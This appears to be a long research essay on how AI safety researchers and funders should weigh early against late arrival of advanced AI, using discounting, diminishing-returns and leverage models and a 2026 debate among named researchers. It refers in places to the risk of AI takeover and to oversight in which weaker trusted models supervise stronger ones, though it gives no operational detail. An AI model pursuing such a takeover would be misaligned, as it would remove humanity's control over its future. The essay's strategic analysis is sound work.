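| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Equivalent single rate |
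|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.819 | 0.247 | 0.533 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |

At the 7% rate, an outcome a century away has almost no weight, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the chance that 1% is right. A constant 4% would give that outcome a weight of 0.018, a tenth of the correct average. Over longer periods, the equivalent rate approaches 1%.

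The result depends on what the planner averages. Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out that if she averages how much a pound invested today would grow, the equivalent rate rises with time instead of falling. After a century, the pound becomes £2.70 at 1% and about £1,100 at 7%. The average is about £550, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. Economists have argued at length over which average suits public investment.

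Weitzman's average is the more natural one for a planner who is unsure how much later outcomes matter morally. She wants to know how much an outcome in 2041 matters compared with the same outcome today, so she can hold the value of today's outcome fixed and average the possible weights on the later one. If she gives equal credence to Ramsey's pure rate of zero and to a pure rate of 3%, an outcome 15 years away gets a weight of (1 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.82, the same as discounting at 1.3% a year.

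The safety team can test how much discounting matters by multiplying its probability that advanced AI arrives in each period by the discounted weight at the period's midpoint. The table shows each period's share of the total, excluding arrival after 2056.

| Arrival | Probability | No discounting | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 30% | 38% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| 2030–2036 | 29% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
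| 2037–2046 | 14% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 2047–2056 | 6% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3% |

The two later decades together have 25% of the weight without discounting, 23% with a 1% discount rate and 15% with a 5% rate. A team that cares about survival has little reason to go above 1%, so discounting should hardly change its plans. Discounting also matters less than views about how the transition would go. Forethought estimates that a 2035 arrival would lead to a future 30 to 50% more valuable than a 2027 arrival, and the team would need a discount rate between 3.3% and 5.1% to cancel that difference.

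### Counting only people alive today

Ramsey's model takes the size of the future population as given (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*). But an AI catastrophe could prevent billions of people from being born. Setting δ to zero therefore doesn't settle whether those missing lives count as a loss.

Bostrom examines what follows if later outcomes don't count for less. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long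 as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting is better than launching immediately if safety research is reducing the risk fast enough. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (k + m₀ + ρ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), k is how fast research reduces the risk and ρ is the discount rate. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, k is 0.105. With no discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. With a 3% discount rate, it is when the risk reaches about 15%.

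| Risk if launched today | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait at 3% | Best wait at 3%, if life afterwards is twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting moves weight towards early arrival in the team's table, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* it usually makes a later launch better. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life is worth only about 33 years today, while the 40 years that people already expect is worth about 18. Because discounting reduces the possible gain far more than what people stand to lose, the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, because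 each year of waiting postpones the improvement.

Bostrom then models safety research as going fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version, the capability is ten years away by default and the starting risk is 20%. A planner who could choose the speed of development would launch 8.7 years ahead of the default date. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

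The waiting times are probably too short even on his own assumptions. An annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that lower death rate, no discounting and a 20% starting risk, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The right wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

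A more basic objection is to the assumption that only existing people matter. Greaves and colleagues estimate, on what they consider cautious assumptions, that 100 trillion people could be expected to live in the future. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay. Suppose each of them would otherwise have lived 1,400 years, or about 19 ordinary lifetimes. If future people count equally, the delay is still worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.001 percentage points. In Bostrom's basic model without discounting, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about two percentage points, or 0.6 at the actual death rate.

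The gap is much smaller if the future is short. Greaves and colleagues assume ten billion people per century. At that rate, with a steady 20% risk of extinction per century, the expected number of future people is only about 40 billion. The choice between launching early and waiting therefore depends both on who counts and on whether Thorstad's pessimist is right about the centuries after AI arrives.

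Life expectancy also leaves out some things that people alive today want. Many would refuse a gamble that might end humanity, however many years it could add to their own lives. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. But concern for family doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now living has died. He says his analysis covers only part of the question and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

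Assuming that only existing people matter also implies that later benefits should count for less, because fewer of those people will be alive to receive them. At today's death rate, a 15-year delay reduces the weight on those benefits by about 11%, and by a little more as the population ages. A planner who accepts the assumption should discount benefits by roughly 1% a year, and should not add a separate allowance for the same deaths.

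## How much present work can change early and late outcomes

So far, the safety team has only guessed that its work can change outcomes three times as much if AI arrives early rather than late. To improve this guess, the team has to estimate how useful today's work will still be when AI arrives and how much work other people will have done by then.

### When each kind of work is worth most

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes the main effects of timing, one of which favours waiting. A researcher who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. She couldn't have known this when she began, but she would have achieved more by starting later with better information.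 Ord calls this effect nearsightedness, because people see distant threats less clearly than near ones.

Four other effects favour starting now:

- Course setting: if a field is moving in the wrong direction, turning it round sooner saves more effort.
- Self-improvement: a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation pays off in every later year.
- Growth: money invested at a few percent above inflation buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thinks that an early hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, though growth slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined.
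- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord is least sure about serial depth. Examples from business suggest that it requires starting only a couple of years earlier.

Ord thought it plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times the value. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility, or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

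This advice depended on a forecast. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for building has passed, and his own median for transformative AI is 2038, so by the same reasoning much more of the effort should now go into specific research.

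Nearsightedness also affects which arrival date to aim at. Researchers today can make better guesses about AI in 2028 than about AI in 2045, because the 2028 systems will probably resemble current ones. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives the example of AI that arrives after a long slump and works differently from today's language models. It is hard to know how to prepare for that now. Nearsightedness is therefore a reason to postpone research aimed at late arrival, and to aim at early arrival if the research has to happen now.

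### Why each extra year of work adds less

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on safety, so each of them adds more to the total. Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument from neglectedness into a calculation in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

Cotton-Barratt needed a rule for how the chance of success depends on total effort, and he had already proposed one for problems that people only have to solve once, such as research questions. He assumes that such a problem has a fixed difficulty, and that people solve it when their total effort reaches that amount. The rule applies when nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten, which he defines roughly as having no amount X for which you are more than 30% sure that the difficulty lies between X and 10X.

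Suppose making advanced AI safe will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains three tenfold steps, and a planner with no better information gives each step a third of the probability. Raising total effort from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds 33 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 33, although it takes ten times as much work.

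In general, if x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties and z is total effort,

chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x),

and one more unit of effort adds 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)). In the example, ln(1,000) is 6.9. One more researcher-year adds 0.014 percentage points when the total is 1,000, but only 0.0014 when the total is 10,000. The value of extra work is proportional to 1 ÷ z.

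The value of an extra year of research today depends on how much work people will have done by the time they need a solution. If the field would otherwise do 10,000 researcher-years of work, one more year today raises the total to 10,001, so it is worth less than it would be if everyone else stopped.

Cotton-Barratt argues that across whole fields, each doubling of effort often adds the same amount of progress. If so, exponentially growing effort should produce steady progress. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, since they have come at a roughly steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially, though he accepts that this may have other causes too.

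### The direct model and the growth model

Cotton-Barratt compared work for "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with work for "AI later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. He left out the possibility of no AI in 70 years, because current work would probably matter less in that case. In his direct model, extra work has no effect on how much other people do:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (probability of early ÷ probability of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early).

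Relevance is his allowance for nearsightedness. The last ratio is upside down because extra work is worth less when the total is larger. He collected estimates from researchers at the institute:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort by the time of arrival, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
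| Work already done by 2015, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the median estimates gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. A year of work aimed at early arrival was therefore worth more than three times as much as a year aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

The growth model assumes instead that work attracts more work. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years on a problem, so one more raises the total by 1%. If the field then grows at a steady percentage rate, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been. The extra year might become 10 extra years on top of 1,000 by an early arrival date, and 100 on top of 10,000 by a late one. Each year is worth a tenth as much in the larger field, so the one extra year now makes the same difference at both dates.

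The arrival date then matters only through its probability. The amount of work people have already done also matters, because one more year of work is a larger percentage of a small total. In 2015 the median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, so early work was worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as late work.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models. The growth model overstates the case for late work because fields eventually stop growing exponentially, while the direct model understates it by ignoring growth. Based on both results, he suggests that people who work on the later problem concentrate on attracting more attention and more researchers.

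With the median estimates, early work is worth more in the direct model if early arrival is more than one fifteenth as likely as late arrival (1.5 × 10 = 15). In the growth model, early arrival must be more than one third as likely.

The individual estimates vary so widely that the direct model gives 0.12 using the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

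The relevance estimates in particular look low compared with Ord's guess. If research loses value at a steady rate and is worth a tenth as much when done 30 years ahead, then work aimed at an arrival 10 years away is about 15 times as relevant as work aimed at one 45 years away. Using 15 instead of 1.5 would raise the direct model's result from 3.3 to more than 30.

### If extra work loses value more slowly

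The direct model relies heavily on the rule that the value of extra work is proportional to 1 ÷ z. Cotton-Barratt says that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the model's conclusions. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new fields. It is unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress, but AI safety was a new field in 2015, so the square root may have been the better rule for it.

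If progress grows with the square root of effort, the value of an extra year of work falls with the square root of total effort. In a field ten times as large, an extra year is worth 3.16 times less, instead of ten times less. The direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16 = 1.04, so early and late work are worth almost the same.

The growth model shifts further towards late work under the square-root rule, because a 1% increase adds more value when the total is large, so the effects no longer cancel. The ratio of early to late value falls from 0.66 to 0.21, which makes late work worth nearly five times as much as early work.

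A minimum difficulty can weaken the argument for focusing on early AI arrival even more. Cotton-Barratt's rule fails if part of the job is predictable and large, such as testing thousands of systems by a known method. Suppose a planner is sure that success will take at least 1,000 researcher-years, and that the field will have done 500 if AI arrives early and 5,000 if it arrives late. One more researcher-year can't lead to success if AI arrives early, so all its value comes from the possibility that AI arrives late.

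Few planners can be sure of that. Say she gives a 50% chance to a difficulty between 1,000 and 100,000, and a 50% chance to the wider range of 100 to 100,000. An extra researcher-year then adds

- for early arrival: half of 0 plus half of 0.029 percentage points, or 0.0145
- for late arrival: half of 0.0043 plus half of 0.0029, or 0.0036

Early work is still four times as valuable if the two dates are equally likely, down from ten times when she used only the wider range. To reverse the result, she would have to be about 86% sure that early success is out of reach.

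### Averaging over uncertain effort

Nobody knows how much work other people will do before 2045, and simply averaging the possible totals gives the wrong answer. Suppose total effort will be 100 researcher-years if AI arrives early. If AI arrives late, the total is equally likely to be 200, because interest fades, or 5,000, because governments join in. The average late total is 2,600, or 26 times the early total.

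But the value of an extra year depends on 1 ÷ effort, so the planner has to average 1 ÷ effort rather than effort itself. The average of 1 ÷ 200 and 1 ÷ 5,000 is 0.0026, which is the value an extra year would have if the total were certain to be about 385. The correct ratio is therefore 3.8. Most of the value of late work comes from the case in which the field stays small, and averaging the totals gives that case too little weight.

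Cotton-Barratt warns more broadly that planners should compare expected values and never average the ratio itself. A planner might consider two theories equally likely, one in which early work is worth 10 and late work 1, and another in which the values are reversed. The ratio of early to late value is then either 10 or 0.1, which averages to about 5. The ratio of late to early also averages to about 5, so each kind of work appears to be five times better than the other. Both have an expected value of 5.5, so they are equally good.

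### The models with present-day probabilities

The ratio of 0.22 came from researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was unlikely within 20 years. Forecasts have changed a great deal since then. The table changes only the probabilities, keeping the 2015 division between "within 20 years" and "20 to 70 years" and the institute's other median estimates.

| Source of the probabilities | Early ÷ late | Direct model | Direct model, square root | Growth model |
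|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 1.04 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 0.73 | 11 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | At least 3 | At least 45 | At least 14 | At least 9 |
| The safety team's mixture | 6.7 | 100 | 32 | 20 |

The figure for the expert panel comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's published dates and assumes that the probability rises evenly between them. If AGI arrives before 2100, the panel gives about a 41% chance that it arrives by the end of 2046 and a 56% chance that it arrives in the following 50 years. Multiplying both numbers by the panel's 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 would not change their ratio.

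The Metaculus figure comes from a question about the "first general AI system", opened in 2020. A copy from October 2025 gives a 75% chance that the system arrives by June 2045, which leaves at most 25% for the later period. The safety team gives 73% to arrival by the end of 2046 and about 11% to the following 50 years.

Early work now comes out ahead in every case, even under the assumptions that favoured late work in 2015. But the other ratios are eleven years old, and some have probably shifted in favour of late work. In 2015 the later problem had received more work. Since then, AI companies have hired safety teams to work on the models they sell, which counts as work on early arrival. If the later problem has now received only half as much work as the early one, the expert panel's growth result falls from 2.2 to 0.36. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort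 currently goes to each arrival date, which would replace this guess.

The 20-year cutoff is also less useful than it was. Cotton-Barratt put it where he thought different strategies became sensible, and said others could move it. A team that puts 73% probability on AI within 20 years needs to know how 2028 differs from 2035 and 2042, which all count as "soon" in his model.

The direct model can be applied to the team's own periods by assuming a growth rate for total effort. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on or fund AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If total effort grows at the same rate, one more researcher-year is worth less the later advanced AI arrives. The table shows that value at the midpoint of each period, relative to its value if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2029.

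| Arrival | Effort grows 10% a year | Effort grows 25% a year | 10%, square root | 25%, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030–2036 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2037–2046 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 2047–2056 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If we use the team's probabilities and average the values rather than the totals, direct work for early arrival has 2.2 times the leverage of direct work for arrival between 2030 and 2056 when effort grows by 10% a year, and 4.8 times when it grows by 25% a year. The team's original guess of three times is within that range.

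Both figures leave out nearsightedness, which would increase the advantage of early work. They also assume that present work has no effect on later work, which is a poor assumption for someone founding an institute or teaching students. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to put more into the problem if they have more time to notice it, so total effort could grow faster than the community has.

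The table gives only leverage. The model results in the previous table already include probability, so the team should not multiply them by probability again.

### Why proportional effort means working on early arrival first

There is another reason for present work to prepare for early arrival, and it doesn't depend on the ratios above. Suppose that only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20, and that preparations for one date are no use for the other.

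Splitting the group of 500 evenly between the early and late cases still gives the late case three times as much work. Each case gets 250 people for the first decade, or 2,500 person-years. If AI hasn't arrived by then, all 500 people switch to the late case and add another 5,000 person-years over the next decade, for a total of 7,500.

The two cases get equal effort, 5,000 person-years each, only if all 500 people spend the whole first decade on the early case. After the early date passes, people can prepare only for the later one.

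The best split of effort depends on the probability of each case and on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, the total effort for each case should be proportional to its probability, as far as timing allows. The group has 10,000 person-years over the two decades and can devote at most 5,000 of them to the early case.

| Chance that AI arrives in 10 years | Best share of the first decade to spend on it, logarithmic returns | Best share, square-root returns |
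|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 60% | 31% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

With logarithmic returns, the best share of the first decade's work to devote to the early case is twice that case's probability, up to 100%. With square-root returns, an unlikely early case deserves much less, because neglecting it does less harm.

Expected growth gives the group reason to spend even more of its time on the early case. If the field doubles to 1,000 people in the second decade, the late case will receive 10,000 person-years even if nobody prepares for it now. With a 30% chance of early arrival and logarithmic returns, the group should spend 90% of the first decade on the early case, compared with 60% if the field doesn't grow.

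But the 500 people can also cause that growth by recruiting. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely and everyone is working on the early case, so that both cases will get 5,000 person-years. An extra person-year is then worth the same in either case. If a year of recruiting adds more than one person-year to the second decade, some of the group should switch from preparing for early arrival to recruiting. Ord guesses that each early hour of recruiting adds a hundred later hours, which is far above that threshold.

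Slow projects are the other exception. Delaney notes that some kinds of international agreement may take many steps that must happen in sequence. If a treaty needs 15 years of negotiation and AI arrives in 20, the group must start within the first five years, while it still doesn't know when AI will arrive. It therefore can't leave all the work for late arrival until the second decade.

### Money, labour and careers

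Funders can save money for the second decade, though nobody can save working hours, so they have to decide how fast to spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool to calculate the best schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. In most cases, their best schedule was 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest.

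An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, presents another model, in which the best rate stays at or below 5% a year even if AI is likely to arrive soon. The essay describes the model as wrong but possibly useful. Since the two models agree only at around 5%, a funder should not treat either schedule as precise.

Forethought expects money to achieve more if AI arrives later. If automated AI R&D comes by 2027, the field will probably be short of skilled people, and funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well before then. A later date gives them time to build organisations and train researchers. It also makes it more likely that they could pay for safety research by human-level AI systems, and the same money could buy far more AI labour than human labour. Forethought thinks that, for preventing an AI takeover,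 researchers and policymakers who can start at once have more influence if AI arrives early, while funders have more if it arrives closer to 2035.

For people early in their careers, growth in their own ability can outweigh the crowding of the field. Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have much more influence if AI arrives later. Suppose a student expects to be ten times as effective in 2042 as in 2028. If total effort grows by 10% a year, her leverage on arrival in 2037–2046 is 10 × 0.28 = 2.8 times her leverage on arrival by 2029. If it grows by 25% a year, the ratio is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, because many more people will have joined by then. Her leverage on the two periods is equal if total effort grows by about 19% a year.

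## The dispute over planning for early or late arrival

In 2026 several researchers argued publicly about whether to prepare for early or late arrival. They disagreed about the growth of the field, among other things. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill published their Forethought note on leverage in January. Ord's essay on broad timelines followed in March. Greenblatt posted a reply under it, and Delaney listed the main arguments on each side.

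Greenblatt, Delaney, Ord, Taylor and MacAskill disagree about how to plan, though none of them defends a narrow forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Greenblatt and Delaney both accept Ord's case for a wide distribution. Greenblatt thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should focus on early arrival. Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more. Taylor and MacAskill think the best target depends on what the work is for.

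Delaney leans towards planning for early arrival and suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. That date is the end of 2029 for the safety team, around 2033 for Ord if the early half of his curve is lognormal, and around 2044 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Two people who follow Delaney's advice could therefore prepare for dates about fifteen years apart.

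### How the level of danger affects the choice

Greenblatt believes that early arrival is riskier and that most kinds of work do more good in riskier cases. He adds that this depends on his views about the size of the risk.

Taylor and MacAskill also expect an AI takeover to be more likely if AI comes early. The most promising methods of preventing one use weaker AI models, which people trust, to supervise stronger ones. These methods work less well when AI abilities rise quickly, and they expect faster rises after an early arrival. Governments would also have less time to react. They think the best counterargument is that early AI is more likely to come from today's methods, which may produce unusually safe models. Today's models learn a great deal about human values because companies train them on human writing, while a system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games would be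 much harder to teach those values.

Delaney calls one argument for early work "firefighting". If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually early arrival. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if automated AI R&D arrives by the end of 2029, and at 10%, 3% and 1% for its three later periods. The chance that AI arrives in each period and causes a catastrophe is then

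- by the end of 2029: 30% × 30% = 9%
- 2030–2036: 29% × 10% = 2.9%
- 2037–2046: 14% × 3% = 0.4%
- 2047–2056: 6% × 1% = 0.1%

Almost three quarters of the danger comes from arrival by the end of 2029, although arrival by then has only a 30% chance. Half of the danger comes from arrival before about the 21st percentile of the team's forecast, which is close to the 20th percentile Delaney uses as his own illustration.

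He also describes an argument for the opposite choice, "playing to your outs", named after the poker term for cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. Someone who thinks disaster is the default should expect that if humanity survives, AI probably came late. She may do more good by improving the odds in cases where AI comes late than by working on an early case that is almost certainly lost.

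Both arguments follow from the logistic success curve, which Delaney mentions. In this model, effort multiplies the odds of success, so the chance of success rises quickly with effort around 50% and slowly near zero or 100%. The table shows how much a project adds to the chance of success if it raises the odds by a tenth regardless of when AI arrives.

| Planner's view | Chance of success if early | Chance of success if late | Gain if early | Gain if late |
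|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 98% | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Worried | 50% | 80% | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | 0.5 points | 2.3 points |

Effort makes the most difference when success and failure are about equally likely. Greenblatt's rule that riskier cases offer more leverage therefore suits the optimist and the worried planner, but not the pessimist. The optimist gets about eight times as much from working on early arrival as on late arrival, while the pessimist gets about five times as much from working on late arrival. Both reason correctly, but they disagree about how likely things are to go wrong by default, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

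### Aiming at a world that will change

The model assumes that a project improves the odds equally at both dates. Greenblatt doubts this because less will have changed if AI arrives soon, so it is easier to design work that fits the circumstances. Delaney adds that the balance of power between countries becomes harder to predict over time.

Ord's essay for Forethought describes how different the world could be by 2035. That year falls two American presidential terms after the current one, and nobody knows who would be in power. A burst financial bubble might have ruined today's leading AI companies. American export controls may have pushed China to build its own strong chip industry, or China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. Double-digit unemployment could have transformed public opinion on AI regulation. Large language models did not exist nine years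 before he wrote, and he expects the next nine years to bring changes of a similar size.

Ord still wants people to take 2035 into account. He wants planners to take more interest in approaches that wouldn't work today, and less in those that depend on today's politics or companies. He also wants them to spend less time on daily AI news. On this view, a changing world makes detailed plans for 2035 less useful but does little to reduce the value of trained researchers, respected institutions or a trusted reputation.

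Greenblatt claims that work aimed at early arrival "transfers" well, meaning that it stays useful if AI comes late. He thinks work aimed at late arrival tends to transfer less well to early arrival. Because circumstances change over time, the first claim is more convincing for people and skills than for plans. A safety plan written around one company's current models would lose most of its value if another company built advanced AI in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill's example of something that does carry over is a community of researchers, who could turn to other problems.

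Delaney argues that a team that wrongly prepares for 2028 has years to make a new plan, while a team that wrongly prepares for 2040 has almost none. He makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community. Taylor and MacAskill add the examples of reaching out to school and university students, building an AI safety community in China, and backing candidates for junior political offices who may later hold senior ones. Delaney also notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to support AI safety rules may prefer to plan for a later government.

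Some work aimed at early arrival might do harm if AI comes late. Greenblatt expects little such harm, but says people who focus on early arrival should still think about it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ord's Forethought essay objected that AI companies use the same reasoning to justify racing. The commenter said that Anthropic and others argue that AI could come soon, so careful people should be at the forefront, and then push the forefront forward. Another commenter answered that such companies would build the technology whatever justification they had. The first replied that people still choose to work for those companies and fund them.

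Ord also worries that safety advocates could have little credibility in 2035 if they give up their principles to please whoever leads the industry or the government today. A group that expects AI in 2028 has little reason to protect its reputation for 2035, so this risk is easy to overlook.

Greenblatt also argues that people reason better about near and concrete events than about distant and abstract ones. He offers no measurements, but Ord accepts much of the point. In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the time when society is least ready.

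### Slow projects with large payoffs

Ord's case for planning for late arrival depends mostly on projects that must grow for years before they have their full effect. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that the organisation has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. He also cites Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them.

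Since AI could arrive before a slow project produces results, the project has to be much better than the fast alternatives. Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because of this risk, which hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The 20% matches his own forecast, and the 50% matches Greenblatt's, which gives an even chance of full automation of AI R&D within five years. Even on Greenblatt's forecast, a slow project with ten times the impact of a fast one would still have five times the fast project's expected value.

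Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts therefore matter less to this part of the argument than how often slow projects are ten times better than fast ones. We can't estimate that from Ord's examples, because both succeeded. If a new organisation has a one in twenty chance of achieving 100 times as much as a fast project, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected impact is only five times as large. Under Greenblatt's forecast, it would be 2.5 times as large. Fast work may also be worth more now because few people are doing it, and Ord accepts that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

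He guesses that, even after allowing for AI timelines, people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Levin, in *Timelines to what*, is more sceptical of slow preparation and says it is better to reach a fire at once "with a less powerful hose" than to arrive late with a stronger one.

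Ord also thinks people confuse regret with error. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI makes useless will feel foolish, but the choice may still have been right given what she knew. A planner who tries to avoid that feeling will choose short projects more often than the probabilities justify.

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of this. He believes people already working on AI risk hedge strongly, and worries that some have gone further and are betting on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

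Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about which arrival dates the field neglects. One, responding to Forethought's essay, argued that the field hedges badly against early arrival because too few people try to delay AI and too many work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. Alignment research is less likely to succeed in time if AI comes soon. The commenter also said that almost no research on other AI problems explains how anyone would solve them on a short timeline. Another, responding to Taylor and MacAskill's note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, thought the community gave medium and long timelines significantly too little priority. Measuring how much effort goes to each arrival date, as Delaney proposes, would test both impressions.

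### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

Taylor and MacAskill avoid some of this disagreement by separating two ways of improving the long-run future.

- **Takeover impact** comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover.
- **Trajectory impact** comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. It equals the improvement in value multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

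Some work does both. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding a takeover without the work and P₁ the chance with it. Let K₀ and K₁ be the value of a future without a takeover, again without and with the work, on a scale from 0 (a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The total gain is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 70% to 71% and the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.21. Its takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 and its trajectory impact is 0.71 × 0.01 = 0.0071, so the total is 0.0091.

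The value of each kind of work depends on how well other people solve the other problem. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and designing better institutions achieves little if AI takes over first. A planner who compares arrival dates only by how much risk she can remove ignores how well others would solve the other problem in each case.

Taylor and MacAskill expect a takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later, which is a reason to focus trajectory work on later dates. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if AI arrives in 2027 and 85% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement to a future without a takeover then does 42% more expected good in the 2045 case. Planning for the 2027 case is better only if the improvement achievable there is at least 42% larger.

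People working on AI safety might be able to do more to improve the future if advanced AI arrives early. They now have close ties to the leading companies, which makes those companies more likely to adopt their ideas, including unusual ones such as concern for the welfare of AI systems. That influence would shrink if a government took over development or if China took the lead. But more years of research might uncover better ways to improve the future. Taylor and MacAskill can't tell which effect is larger, so they base their conclusion on the lower risk of takeover.

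They therefore tentatively advise people who do this kind of work to plan for later dates such as 2045. For preventing a takeover, they advise direct workers who can start at once to plan for early arrival, and funders to plan for dates closer to 2035.

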